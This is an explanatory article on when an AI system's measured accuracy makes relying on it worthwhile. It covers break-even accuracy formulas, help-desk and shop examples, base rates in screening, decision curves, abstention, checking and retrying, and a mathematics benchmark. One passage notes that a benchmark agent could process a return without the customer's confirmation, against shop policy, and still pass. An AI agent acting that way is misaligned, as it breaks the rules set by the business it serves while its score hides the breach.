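# Capability thresholds: when a measured ability becomes practically useful

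## What does it mean for a measured ability to be useful?

A threshold of usefulness is the level of measured performance above which using an AI system in a stated way is better than doing without it. Most measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and most results are percentages. A percentage alone is not enough to decide whether to use the system. A coding tool that repairs three software faults in ten can be worth using if the engineer's existing tests expose the seven bad repairs within seconds. A tool that calculates drug doses correctly 95 times in 100 should not be used on a ward where nobody checks the dose. Finding the threshold requires examining the job, who does it now and the consequences of a mistake, as well as the model.

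### Benchmarks, scores and success rates

In AI research, a benchmark is a dataset paired with a scoring metric, according to the definition that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adopts. The word comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark used as a reference point for elevations, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Each question or problem in the dataset is a test item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. These two terms follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some items have an answer key, while others need a person or another language model to apply a rubric, which is a grading scheme with explicit criteria for each mark.

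*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents, systems that act through software tools as well as writing text, on customer-service work. A language model plays the customer. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear the figure for both. The agent can look up and change orders in a database, and it has the shop's written policy to follow. It scores one if, at the end of the conversation, the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores zero. The retail part of the benchmark has 115 such tasks, and the overall score is the average across them. When the tester runs every task several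 times, the overall score is the average of the tasks' pass rates.

A pass-or-fail score is a success rate, the share of attempts at a given kind of task that meet the stated standard. Scores from benchmarks that give partial marks or only rank systems against each other cannot be read this way. The standard also needs stating because it is often a matter of judgement. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability of an "acceptable" response, because "correct" has no clear meaning for something like an image generator. A stricter standard for what is acceptable lowers the success rate even when the system has not changed.

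A success rate also depends on which tasks it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is harder to estimate precisely. A shop considering buying the system wants a third figure, the success rate on its own customers' messages, which is unknown until someone tests the system on them.

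### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose two systems each face ten kinds of request, and both succeed 60% of the time. One always handles six kinds and always fails at the other four, while the other succeeds six times in ten on every kind. A manager can send the four failing kinds to staff and leave the rest to the first system, but can't divide the work this way with the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between failing on an identifiable set of tasks and failing unpredictably at the same rate. Someone who sees only the average can't tell the two systems apart. That is a reason to publish results item by item, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for, and to keep full records of every run, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation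 and Science advises because mean accuracy is not enough on its own.

Accuracy is even more misleading when the cases to be detected are rare. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) begins with an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well without ever finding a cancer.

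The average also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A badly formatted answer and a deleted set of files each count as one failed attempt. In the melanoma case, plain accuracy gives a false alarm and a miss the same weight, even though a false alarm leads to a further examination and some anxiety, while a miss can leave a cancer untreated.

Usefulness also depends on whether the user can notice errors. The essay *Are better models better?* contrasts two requests to a chatbot. If the user asks for a draft email, the mistakes are easy to see and fix. If the user asks how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980, they can't tell a wrong number from a right one without looking up the census, which is the job they wanted to hand over. Benchmark graders can catch both kinds of error because they have an answer key, which the user lacks.

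Even the answer key can miss errors. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids, and still pass the item because the database ends up in the right state. The errors that people discover in ordinary use are also a biased sample. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) treat the chance of discovery separately. In their example of radiologists who use AI to read scans, a missed cancer routinely sets off a review, but hardly anyone investigates a cancer that the radiologist caught thanks to the AI, so the hospital will hear far more about the harm the system did than about the good.

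### The four parts of a threshold

A threshold of usefulness has four parts: a measured quantity, a stated use, a fallback, and a rule for comparing the system with the fallback. The claim "ninety per cent is good enough" is incomplete because it doesn't specify all four.

Evaluations often measure the success rate, but the purpose may call for a different measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer worried about missing strong candidates should measure what share of them the software selects, while one who wants to keep weak candidates out should measure what share of those selected are strong. The same software can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

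Stating the use means specifying what the output is for, who sees it first and what happens if it is wrong. According to *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), how much imperfection people will accept depends on the stakes, whether they can undo the mistake and how much effort it takes to check the output.

The fallback is what people would do without the AI system: a person does the task, an older tool does it, or nobody does. Economists call it the outside option. Enthusiasts and critics of AI both easily forget it. Enthusiasts compare a system with nothing when a competent person already does the job, and critics compare it with perfection. Lehner and Yeo insist on comparing against the decisions that the same people would have made unaided. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how much the fallback matters with the example of a hospital where dermatologists see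 high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to spot a suspicious mole. A system that replaces the dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, but one that only supplements the general practitioner may be worth having even if it performs less well.

The comparison usually uses an average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic theory paper, describes a user who cannot tell in advance which tasks the model does well, and who adopts it if its expected value is at least that of the alternative. Stricter rules are sometimes right. A hospital might require the system to match its best doctor rather than its average one, or to reach the required level for every group of patients separately, or it might reject any system whose worst error is bad enough, whatever the average. Whoever sets the rule must also choose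 whether the measured score or the low end of its margin of error has to clear the level. These choices depend on how much harm is tolerable and to whom, which no test result can determine.

### One score, two uses

A hypothetical shop receives 1,000 customer messages a day. In a trial, an AI system drafts replies, and an experienced employee judges that 90% of them could be sent unchanged. The figures that follow are invented and exclude the cost of running the system, but the pattern they show does not depend on either choice.

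In one setup, every draft goes to a member of staff, who sends it, edits it or throws it away. Without the drafts, the same person would write every reply from scratch, which takes four minutes. Reading a draft takes half a minute, so a good draft saves three and a half minutes, and a bad one wastes only half a minute even if the person has to start over. Over a day, the good drafts save more than 50 hours and the bad ones waste less than one. With 90% of its drafts good, the system is far above the threshold for this use.

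If the shop instead sends the replies unread, with the same fallback, each good reply saves the full four minutes, so the 900 good ones save 60 hours. But customers also receive the 100 bad ones. Some are only clumsy, while others give the wrong deadline for a return or promise a refund that the shop does not owe. If correcting each bad reply takes an hour of staff time on average, the shop spends 100 hours on corrections to save 60. The score is still 90%, but that is below the threshold for this use.

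Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about agents in general. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They suggest that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

The boundary between the two uses is less firm than it seems. If staff fall behind on their queue and start approving drafts at a glance, the shop has moved from the first use to the second without anyone deciding to. It can also move deliberately and gradually, by letting the system answer alone only on questions where a mistake would do little harm, such as those about opening hours.

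The arithmetic of usefulness needs only a few quantities, and the shop supplies an example of each.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| p | Success rate: the share of attempts that meet the stated standard | 90% of replies fit to send |
| G | Gain from a correct output, measured against the fallback | Four minutes saved, if the reply goes out unread |
| L | Loss from an uncaught wrong output, measured against the fallback | An hour of staff time to put things right |
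| p* | Break-even accuracy: the success rate at which gains and losses are equal | Somewhat above 90% for unread replies |
| a | Cost of one AI attempt | The provider's charge for one draft |
| c | Cost of checking one output | Half a minute of reading |
| H | Cost of a person doing the task instead | Four minutes of writing |

"Measured against the fallback" means that the old way of doing the task counts as zero gain. If the old way is a person doing the task, the gain already includes the saved cost of that person's work, so adding the saving separately would count it twice.

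### Three things called thresholds

A claim that a model has crossed a threshold can refer to usefulness or to safety. The threshold of usefulness is the point where a model becomes worth using. A capability threshold is part of a safety framework, the document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities. It describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The safeguards apply once a model has the ability or once the developer cannot show that the model lacks it. A cautious developer therefore adds safeguards when it cannot rule the ability out, whereas a sensible shop needs evidence that a system works before letting it write to customers.

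People also speak of a threshold when the scores of successive models stay near the bottom of a benchmark and then climb steeply. Such a jump, which may come partly from the scoring rule, is a feature of the curve and doesn't depend on the user or the fallback. The shop's system could go from 20% to 80% in a single release and still be unfit to send replies unread. On the figures above, a rise from 93% to 94% would take it from losing the shop time to saving it, though nobody would notice the change on a chart.

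The point at which a model becomes worth using thus depends on the user's situation as well as on the model. With the same model, the shop could tolerate more errors if replies took longer to write, and fewer if a change in consumer law made a mistaken promise more expensive. Many uses need far less than the best model available, and *When will language models be good enough?* asks whether a taco recipe requires one that can solve open problems in mathematics. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The developer has to justify one for the system's intended purpose.

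## How accurate must a system be before relying on it pays?

If a shop sends AI-drafted replies without reading them, how often the drafts must be right depends on how much a good reply saves and how much a bad one costs. The same calculation works for any task where nobody checks the output before using it.

### Break-even accuracy

A system's output is correct with probability p, which gains the user G, and wrong with probability 1 − p, which costs the user L. The average result per task, measured against the fallback, is

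pG − (1 − p)L

and relying on the system pays when this average is above zero. The break-even accuracy, p*, is the value of p at which it equals zero:

pG = (1 − p)L

pG + pL = L

p* = L / (G + L)

In the shop, a good unread reply saves 4 minutes and a bad one costs 60, so p* is 60/64, or 93.75%.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the loss from an error (L) to the gain from a success (G), which is the number of correct outputs needed to make up for one wrong one. If the loss equals the gain, the system has to be right half the time. If the loss is nine times the gain, the system has to be right 90% of the time, and at 99 times the gain, 99%. The threshold can be very low when errors do little harm. For example, a program that guesses which file an employee will open next and loads it in advance wastes only a little computing when it guesses wrong. If a right guess saves four times as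 much as a wrong one wastes, 20% accuracy is enough.

If each attempt carries a charge *a*, the gain G falls by *a* and the loss L rises by *a*. Their sum stays the same, so the accuracy threshold rises by *a*/(G + L).

### A help desk

OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a guide for software developers, contains a worked example about a customer-service help desk. A case that the AI solves in place of a person saves $20. Most failures end with the case going to a person after all, at a cost of $40. In 5% of failures, the customer is frustrated enough to leave, which costs the company $1,000. The average loss from a failure is therefore

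L = 0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $88

and p* is 88/108, or 81.5%. Out of 1,000 cases, 815 successes save $16,300 and 185 failures cost $16,280. These figures are a vendor's illustration, not data from a real help desk.

More than half of the $88 comes from the one failure in twenty that loses a customer, so the threshold is sensitive to how often that happens.

| Share of failures that lose a customer | Average loss (L) | Break-even accuracy (p*) |
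|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.00 | 66.7% |
| 1% | $49.60 | 71.3% |
| 5% | $88.00 | 81.5% |
| 10% | $136.00 | 87.2% |

OpenAI says 85% accuracy could be acceptable if the failures were mainly early handovers to staff. By its figures, a system that is right 85% of the time saves a company $3,800 per 1,000 cases if 5% of failures lose a customer, but costs it $3,400 if 10% do. The break-even share is about 7.6%. A company would struggle to tell whether its share is above or below that. In a trial of 1,000 cases with 150 failures, the difference between 5% and 10% is seven or eight customers, some of whom might also have left after talking to a person. The trial would measure the success rate much more precisely than the loss from failures.

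An average over all failures also hides differences between types of case. If a wrongly resolved fraud case cost $5,000 and a correct one still saved $20, the system would have to be right on 99.6% of fraud cases to break even. According to OpenAI, the help desk kept people in charge of such cases and used the AI as an assistant.

### The person's own mistakes

The help-desk calculation leaves out the mistakes that the staff would have made. Suppose a person does the task correctly with probability q and costs H, and any error costs D, whoever makes it. The average cost per task is H + (1 − q)D with the person and a + (1 − p)D with the system. The system is cheaper when

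a + (1 − p)D < H + (1 − q)D

which rearranges to

p > q − (H − a)/D

The threshold above is the earlier formula with the fallback written out. Compared with a person who sometimes errs, a correct output gains (H − a) + (1 − q)D and a wrong one loses qD − (H − a). Dividing the loss by their sum, D, gives the threshold. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) derives a condition of the same form for choosing between an agent and a chatbot.

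Suppose a person is right 98% of the time and costs $10 per task, while a system costs $0.50. If an error costs $100, the $9.50 saved per task makes up for a drop of 9.5 percentage points in accuracy, so the system pays if it is right more than 88.5% of the time. If an error costs $1,000, the same saving makes up for a drop of less than one point, and the threshold rises to about 97%.

Matching human accuracy is therefore the right standard when the system saves nothing, or when the saving is tiny compared with the cost of an error. It is too strict when the system is cheap and errors are moderately costly. At $100 per error, the system in the example could make more than five times as many mistakes as the person and still save money overall. This assumes that the company bears the cost of the errors. If customers bear it, the system may be profitable for the company even though the company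 and its customers lose money overall.

Human accuracy can also be too low a threshold. A clerk's mistake usually affects one customer, while a fault in a model can recur in thousands of conversations before anyone notices. Suppose an error costs $100 when the person makes it but $1,000 when the system does. The system then has to be right 98.85% of the time for relying on it to pay, which is more often than the person is right. If nobody would otherwise do the task, the threshold depends only on what a correct output is worth and what a wrong one costs.

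### Rare events

In screening and monitoring, the numbers of false alarms and missed cases depend on how common the real cases are.

Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test flags 95% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Of the 590 alarms, only 95 are correct, or about 16%.

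As with melanoma, a program that clears everyone would have higher overall accuracy than the test, at 99% against 95%. The share of alarms that are correct, 16% here, also depends on how common the condition is in the population tested. With the same test, it would be 68% in a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, and 95% on a benchmark with equal numbers of sick and healthy cases. A developer who reports only the benchmark result gives a hospital very little idea of how many false alarms to expect.

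Other software can sometimes remove most false alarms before anyone looks at them. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) model the costs of a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. They assume that only 15% of low-severity alerts are real and that conventional software removes the rest before they reach an analyst. Without such a filter, whether an alarm that is right 16% of the time is worth acting on depends on what the action costs and what it prevents.

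### When a probability is high enough to act on

Doctors faced this problem long before they had AI systems. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, start from the doctor's estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease. Let G be the benefit of treating a patient who has it and L the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability is above a treatment threshold, t, where

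t = L / (G + L)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the treatment threshold t in the same steps as p*, but p* is the minimum success rate for a system over many tasks, while t is the minimum probability that a particular patient is ill. If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, t is 10%, and an alarm that is right 16% of the time justifies treatment. If it does only four times as much good, t is 20%, and the same alarm doesn't justify treatment.

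Pauker and Kassirer also worked out when a test is worth doing. If the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, because even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat. If it is above a "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease too likely to go untreated. The result can change the decision only between the two thresholds. For the 95% test and a treatment threshold of 10%, that range runs from about 0.6% to about 68% if the test is free and harmless. A cost or risk from the test narrows the range. An AI system that reads scans is also a test, so its output should not change the doctor's decision for patients outside the range.

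Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the treatment threshold to score prediction models by their consequences. The score is the net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of patients with the disease, and w is the odds at the threshold, t/(1 − t), which equals L/G. The first term is the share of all patients the test correctly flags. The second term is the share it wrongly flags, weighted by the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct flag.

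For the 95% test at 1% prevalence and a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9 and the net benefit is 0.0095 − 0.0055, or 0.004. That is as good as finding 40 sick patients in every 10,000 with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, w is 1/4 and the net benefit is about −0.003. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a hospital with that threshold would do better without the test. The program that clears everyone also has a net benefit of zero, even though it is 99% accurate.

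Patients and doctors weigh these harms differently, so the method calculates net benefit over a range of thresholds. A decision curve plots the results for the model beside those for treating everyone and treating no one. Users then need to agree only on a plausible range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil removal. These lie above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% and below the level at which it would be unreasonable not to intervene. The help desk could likewise test a range of values for the share of failures that lose a customer. If the system paid at every value between 1% and 10%, the company would not need to know the exact figure.

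### Leaving uncertain cases to people

A system can abstain on some cases and hand them to a person. For those cases, the company is in the same position as if it had used the fallback, apart from the cost of the handover. So only the system's accuracy on the cases it answers has to exceed p*.

If a help-desk system is right 75% of the time and L is still $88, the company loses $7,000 when the system answers all 1,000 cases. Suppose the system can identify 300 cases on which it is right only half the time, and passes those to staff. It gets 600 of the other 700 right, which is 86%. The company gains $12,000 from the successes and loses $8,800 on the failures, so it is $3,200 ahead if handovers are free.

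If a correct answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and each handover costs h, the system should abstain when its chance of being right on a case is below (L − h)/(G + L). It should never abstain if a handover costs as much as a wrong answer. At $5 per handover, the threshold is 77%. At $40, it is 44%, and the company would do better to let the system try the 300 doubtful cases, because it gets half of them right.

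Handing cases to a person also works only if something distinguishes the hard cases from the easy ones. If the system handed over 300 cases at random, it would still be right on only 75% of the rest, and the company would lose $4,900 instead of $7,000. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to ask the customer for more information when it isn't confident, or to hand over to a person when the customer's intention is unclear, but a model that is confident in a wrong answer would do neither.

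Theoretical work supports dividing cases by confidence. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) of how to allocate classification decisions between people and a predictive system. The best policy gives the system the cases on which it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones. Once cases are divided this way, also showing people the system's predictions adds little.

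If the system takes the easy cases, staff are left with the harder ones, which may take longer and lead to more mistakes. If they do take longer, the average time staff used to spend on a case overstates the time the system saves on an easy one.

### The cost of reaching the required accuracy

These thresholds leave out the cost of building the system or adapting it to the job. If that cost is F, spread over n cases, the break-even accuracy becomes (L + F/n)/(G + L). Suppose the help desk spends $100,000 on its system. Over 100,000 cases, that is $1 a case, and the threshold rises from 81.5% to 82.4%. Over 10,000 cases, it is $10 a case, and the threshold is 90.7%. At 5,000 cases, the system would have to be perfect to break even, and with fewer cases it would lose money at any accuracy.

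Svanberg, Li and colleagues (*Beyond AI Exposure*, 2024) estimated how much such costs limit automation by computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in a US government database of occupations that a vision system might do, such as checking products for damage. For each task, they surveyed people familiar with it about how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the pay of the workers who do the task now.

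Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so a system that took over the checks would save roughly $14,000 a year. They put the engineering cost of a typical custom system at $1.765 million, plus about $243,000 a year for maintenance. Greater accuracy adds to the cost, because the exponent in their cost formula implies that halving the error rate takes around 300 times as many training examples.

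"Beyond AI Exposure" found that at the costs of the time, US firms would profit from automating tasks that accounted for only 23% of the pay for vision work. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share rose to 49%. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, the share rose to 88%, because the fixed costs would be spread over far more work.

The estimate is weaker on accuracy than on cost. About 40% of the tasks required more than 95% accuracy, but the data behind the cost formula included no systems that accurate, so the costs for those tasks are extrapolated. The survey respondents may also have had only a vague idea of how many errors were acceptable. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system had to match the minimum accuracy expected of a worker, which is stricter than necessary when the system is much cheaper and its errors are tolerable.

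Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, have since dropped the assumption that a system does either all of a task or none of it. In their model, the firm chooses how much accuracy to buy, and people do the remaining work. At the level of a single firm, work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, mostly in part rather than in full. The earlier estimate was 23%, but the two models differ too much for the drop to show that automation has become less attractive.

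The larger change since 2024 is that many firms no longer start with a custom system. They can rent a general-purpose model that is already accurate enough for some tasks, or adapt one cheaply. OpenAI's *Model selection*, another guide for developers, describes a fake-news classification experiment using models that are now old. It assumes that a correct classification saves $50 and a wrong one costs $300, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 85.7%. A general model with a basic prompt was right 84.5% of the time. A smaller model, trained further on 1,000 labelled examples, reached 91.5% and cost $0.21 to run on 1,000 articles. At the assumed values, the improvement turns a loss of $4,250 per 1,000 articles into a gain of $20,250. The running cost excludes labelling the examples and setting up the system, but even with that work the total would be far below $1.765 million.

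Adopting even a cheap model brings other costs, such as training staff and changing procedures. Casoria and colleagues simulated security operations centres and found that most of the configurations they tried lost money. The profitable ones used highly accurate rented models and had low set-up costs and little uncertainty about performance. The researchers relied partly on expert judgement and assumed that analysts catch and redo every wrong answer. To allow for missed errors, they divide the daily saving left after set-up costs by the cost of one missed error. If $500 a day is left and a missed attack costs $100,000, the centre breaks even at one miss every 200 days.

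## How do checking and retrying change the accuracy that is needed?

If someone checks every output before using it, a wrong one usually wastes only the attempt and the time spent spotting the mistake. The system can then be useful at a far lower accuracy than if nobody checked its outputs. The accuracy it needs depends mainly on how much effort the checks take and how reliably they catch mistakes.

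### When someone checks every output

Suppose a person takes H minutes to do a task, an AI attempt costs a, and checking its output costs c. If the check always gives the right verdict and a person does the tasks that the system fails, the average cost per task is

a + c + (1 − p)H

The system pays when this is less than H, which puts the break-even accuracy at

p* = (a + c) / H

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, an attempt by the system costs the equivalent of 2 minutes, and checking the result takes 10 minutes. Then p* is 12/60, or 20%, so the system can fail four times in five and still be worth trying. If the check takes 50 minutes because the checker has to redo most of the work, p* rises to 52/60, or about 87%. The coding tool that repairs three faults in ten therefore wastes the time of an engineer who has to read every repair closely.

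After a failed attempt, the system can try again instead of handing the task to a person. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, regardless of earlier failures, success takes 1/p attempts on average, and the expected time is (a + c)/p. That is less than H when p is above (a + c)/H, which is the same threshold as before, because each attempt spends a + c for a chance p of saving H. Above the threshold, though, retrying saves more time than making a single attempt. At 30% accuracy, making one attempt and handing failures to a person takes 54 minutes on average, while retrying until success takes 40. Attackers can often retry in this way too, because they see at once whether an attempt has worked.

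Checks also reject some correct outputs. If the check rejects one correct output in ten, the 20% threshold rises to about 22% (20% ÷ 0.9).

### Tasks that fail every time

Retrying is worthwhile only if a task that has failed once has a fair chance of succeeding next time. Suppose one system has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while another always succeeds on 30% of tasks and never on the rest. With one attempt per task, both take 54 minutes on average. If the user allows up to five attempts before a person takes over, the average falls to 43 minutes for the first system but rises to 88 minutes for the second. That is worse than having no system, because seven tasks in ten use up an hour of attempts and checks before the person starts. The figure to compare with (a + c)/H is therefore the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that the earlier ones failed, which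 can be far below the average success rate.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much retrying helped the models of that time. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults reported in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of the problems, when the best single-attempt result by any system was 43%. Five attempts each solved just under 30%, but would have solved 58% if every problem had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt.

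Five attempts with the cheap model solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger models of the day, and cost less than a third as much. But retrying doesn't help if the chance of success on each attempt is zero or close to it. Brown and colleagues also gave eight models from the older Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming contests, and none of them solved any.

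### Errors that get past the check

Now let a share m of the wrong outputs pass the check. L here is the full cost of such an error, with nothing taken off for the hour that the person didn't spend on the task. A wrong output then costs H if the checker catches it and L if not, so the average cost per task is

a + c + (1 − p)((1 − m)H + mL)

and the break-even accuracy becomes

p* = 1 − (H − a − c) / ((1 − m)H + mL)

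Suppose the checker misses one error in ten and each missed error wastes 600 minutes. The average time lost to a wrong output, beyond the attempt and the check, rises from 60 minutes to 114, and the accuracy threshold rises from 20% to about 58%. The 10% miss rate is an assumption. The actual rate has to be measured, and it varies with the person and the job.

Retrying until an output passes the check also leaves this threshold unchanged, but at low success rates most of the outputs that pass may be wrong. If the system is right 20% of the time and the check misses one error in ten, 29% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the system is right only 3% of the time, 76% are wrong. To reduce that 76% to about 3%, the check would have to miss only one error in a thousand.

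Without an automatic checker, the user still has to pick out the right answer from many attempts. Brown and colleagues studied mathematics questions for which they had no such checker. With 100 attempts per question, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the correct answer at least once for 82.9% of the questions, and with 10,000 attempts for 98.44%. To choose among the answers, they tried taking the most common one and using a second model to score them. The best of these methods chose the correct answer for 40.50% of the questions with 100 attempts and only 41.41% with 10,000.

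Software tests are better checks, but they can be inconsistent. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results for the same repair from one run to the next. With such tests, each retry gives a wrong repair another chance to pass by luck.

### A success rate of 3%

Checks can come closest to perfect in mathematical proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures, posed or studied by Paul Erdős, that nobody had settled as of August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures that were difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A separate program then confirms that the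 proof is valid and proves the stated conjecture rather than an easier one.

Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models settled none. A 3% success rate, which would count as failure on most benchmarks, can be useful here because a failed attempt leaves the problem open, and the user can discard it without a mathematician reading it. When checking costs almost nothing, the break-even accuracy is the price of an attempt divided by the value of a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, so the system is worth using for anyone who values a solution at more than that. Their estimate is based on two successes. If the 68 are treated as a random sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for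 the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, which puts the cost per solution between about $3,000 and more than $80,000.

Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups showed how unevenly the successes fall.

| Conjecture | Attempts that settled it | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
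| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Retrying after a failure was reasonable for three of these conjectures but achieved nothing for the 56 others, at least with this model and these budgets. All the attempts cost over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is more than $40,000 for each of the five conjectures settled, although some of the money was spent settling the same ones again.

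Requiring proofs in Lean also makes them easy to check but harder to write. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because nobody had yet written a Lean proof of a result it relied on. A system may therefore find a correct argument but fail the benchmark because it can't write the argument in Lean. First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs, but experts have to review them. In its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and the organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

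Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Those 17 solutions don't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because developers often don't disclose how many problems they tried or what they spent.

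### When to stop checking

As a system improves, the checker finds fewer errors for the same effort. An unread output costs a + (1 − p)L on average. Checking adds c to every task and saves L − H on each error that the checker catches, so it stops paying when p is above

1 − c / ((1 − m)(L − H))

In the running example this is 1 − 10/486, or about 98%. The average time per task, in minutes, shows where each way of working is best.

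| Accuracy | Person does the task | AI with checking | AI without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 69 | 302 |
| 70% | 60 | 46 | 182 |
| 90% | 60 | 23 | 62 |
| 95% | 60 | 18 | 32 |
| 99% | 60 | 13 | 8 |

Below 58% accuracy, it is best for the person to do the task. From 58% to 98%, it is best to use the system and check its output, and above 98% it is best to use the output without checking it. Using the system without checks becomes cheaper than having the person do the task at about 90% accuracy, so a company that compares only those two options will stop checking too early.

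At 98% accuracy, dropping the checks is the cheapest choice, but it raises the share of tasks that end in an uncaught error from about 0.2% to 2%. A slightly better model thus leads to about ten times as many wrong outputs in use. If L leaves out what errors cost customers, the true threshold for dropping the checks is higher.

When checking takes a long time, it may not be worthwhile at any accuracy. If a check takes 50 minutes, a checked system needs 93% accuracy to save time over doing the work by hand, but at that accuracy, using the output unchecked takes less time overall than either. As accuracy rises, the best policy switches directly from doing everything by hand to checking nothing. In this example, that happens whenever a check takes more than about 47 minutes.

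*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies the same three ways of working when the worker chooses among them and the employer bears much of the losses from failure. According to *The verification divide*, an online training module, the paper was accepted in 2026 by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In the model, a worker decides what share of tasks to hand to the AI and how hard to check the results. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and some workers catch more than others for the same effort. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share handed over, so the best share is either all or nothing. A tiny difference in checking ability can change which of the two is best.

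In Huang and colleagues' illustrations, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Their formulas imply that of two equally fast workers with almost the same ability to spot errors, one does every task by hand while the other delegates every task. The one who delegates catches about 35% of the AI's errors and gets 74% of tasks right. This worker comes out ahead because delegation saves effort, but the employer, which loses twice as much as the worker from a failure, does slightly worse.

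A more accurate AI can make results even worse. With the same values, a slower worker who is bad at spotting errors works by hand when the AI is right 64% of the time, and gets 75% of tasks right. When the AI improves to 65%, that worker does better to let it do every task and leave its output unchecked, and the share of tasks done right drops to 65%. In this model, the worker is responding to the costs he or she bears, not being lazy or overconfident. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking, where an employer can observe it, shrinks the range of workers whose output gets worse.

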